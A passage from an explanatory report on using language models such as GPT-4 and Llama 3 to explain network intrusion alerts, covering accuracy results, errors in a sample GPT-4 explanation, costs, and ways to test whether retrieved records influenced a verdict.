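| Llama 3, enriched prompt | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, flow only | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, enriched prompt | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The extra information helped the models a lot, especially GPT-4. Houssel and colleagues retrieved it with ordinary database lookups, because a program can find an address's exact history without a similarity search. These models are older, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

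The enriched explanation that Houssel and colleagues print as an example of the improvement still contains some errors. GPT-4 calls it suspicious that the flow has flags for opening, acknowledging and closing a connection. Any TCP connection that opens and closes normally has all of these, including the login record at the start of this report.

GPT-4's explanation also cites the connection's extremely long duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, or 71 minutes, as evidence of an intruder. That number is almost certainly a recording error. A 32-bit microsecond counter wraps around after 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more than the recorded value, and the same record gives a duration of 47 milliseconds in each direction. The listed data rate also fits 47 milliseconds and is about 90,000 times too high for 71 minutes. The connection probably lasted about 47 milliseconds, and a software fault probably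 produced the longer figure.

A detector could make the same mistake, and so could a nearest-neighbour search that compares raw durations. But the mistake is harder to spot in an explanation, where the analyst reads a confident sentence about a persistent connection instead of seeing an odd number.

The test also included no false alarms, although on the example network 91% of the alerts sent for explanation would be harmless flows. Because the model is told that the flow is malicious and prompted for reasons, it will probably find some for a harmless flow too. Houssel and colleagues recommend studies with network operators, which could show whether the explanations help operators tell real alerts from false ones.

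Llama 3 took about six seconds to write each enriched explanation on a local graphics card. At the GPT-4 prices Houssel and colleagues list, a thousand explanations would cost about $11. Explaining all 10,940 alerts would therefore cost about $125 a day, while explaining every flow would cost more than $11,000.

Unlike eX-NIDS, ReGAIN must cite the identifiers of the retrieved records that support its verdict. But Shajarian and colleagues measured only whether the verdicts were right. Their human experts labelled traffic but didn't rate the explanations, whose clarity and usefulness the paper leaves to future work. Because their system depends on a remote model, they consider it better suited to investigating past traffic than to live monitoring.

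A cited neighbour doesn't show why the model gave a record its label. The model might have given that label because most of the other records had it, or because it came last in the list.

An analyst can test whether a cited record affected a verdict by removing it from the prompt and running the model again, then doing the same with a record the model didn't cite. If the verdict changes only when the cited record is missing, that record probably mattered. When all five retrieved neighbours have the same label, removing one will rarely change the verdict, so a better test is to change the labels of several and see when the verdict flips. At RAG-IDS's speed, five extra runs take about ten seconds, which is short compared with the five minutes an analyst is about to spend on the alert.
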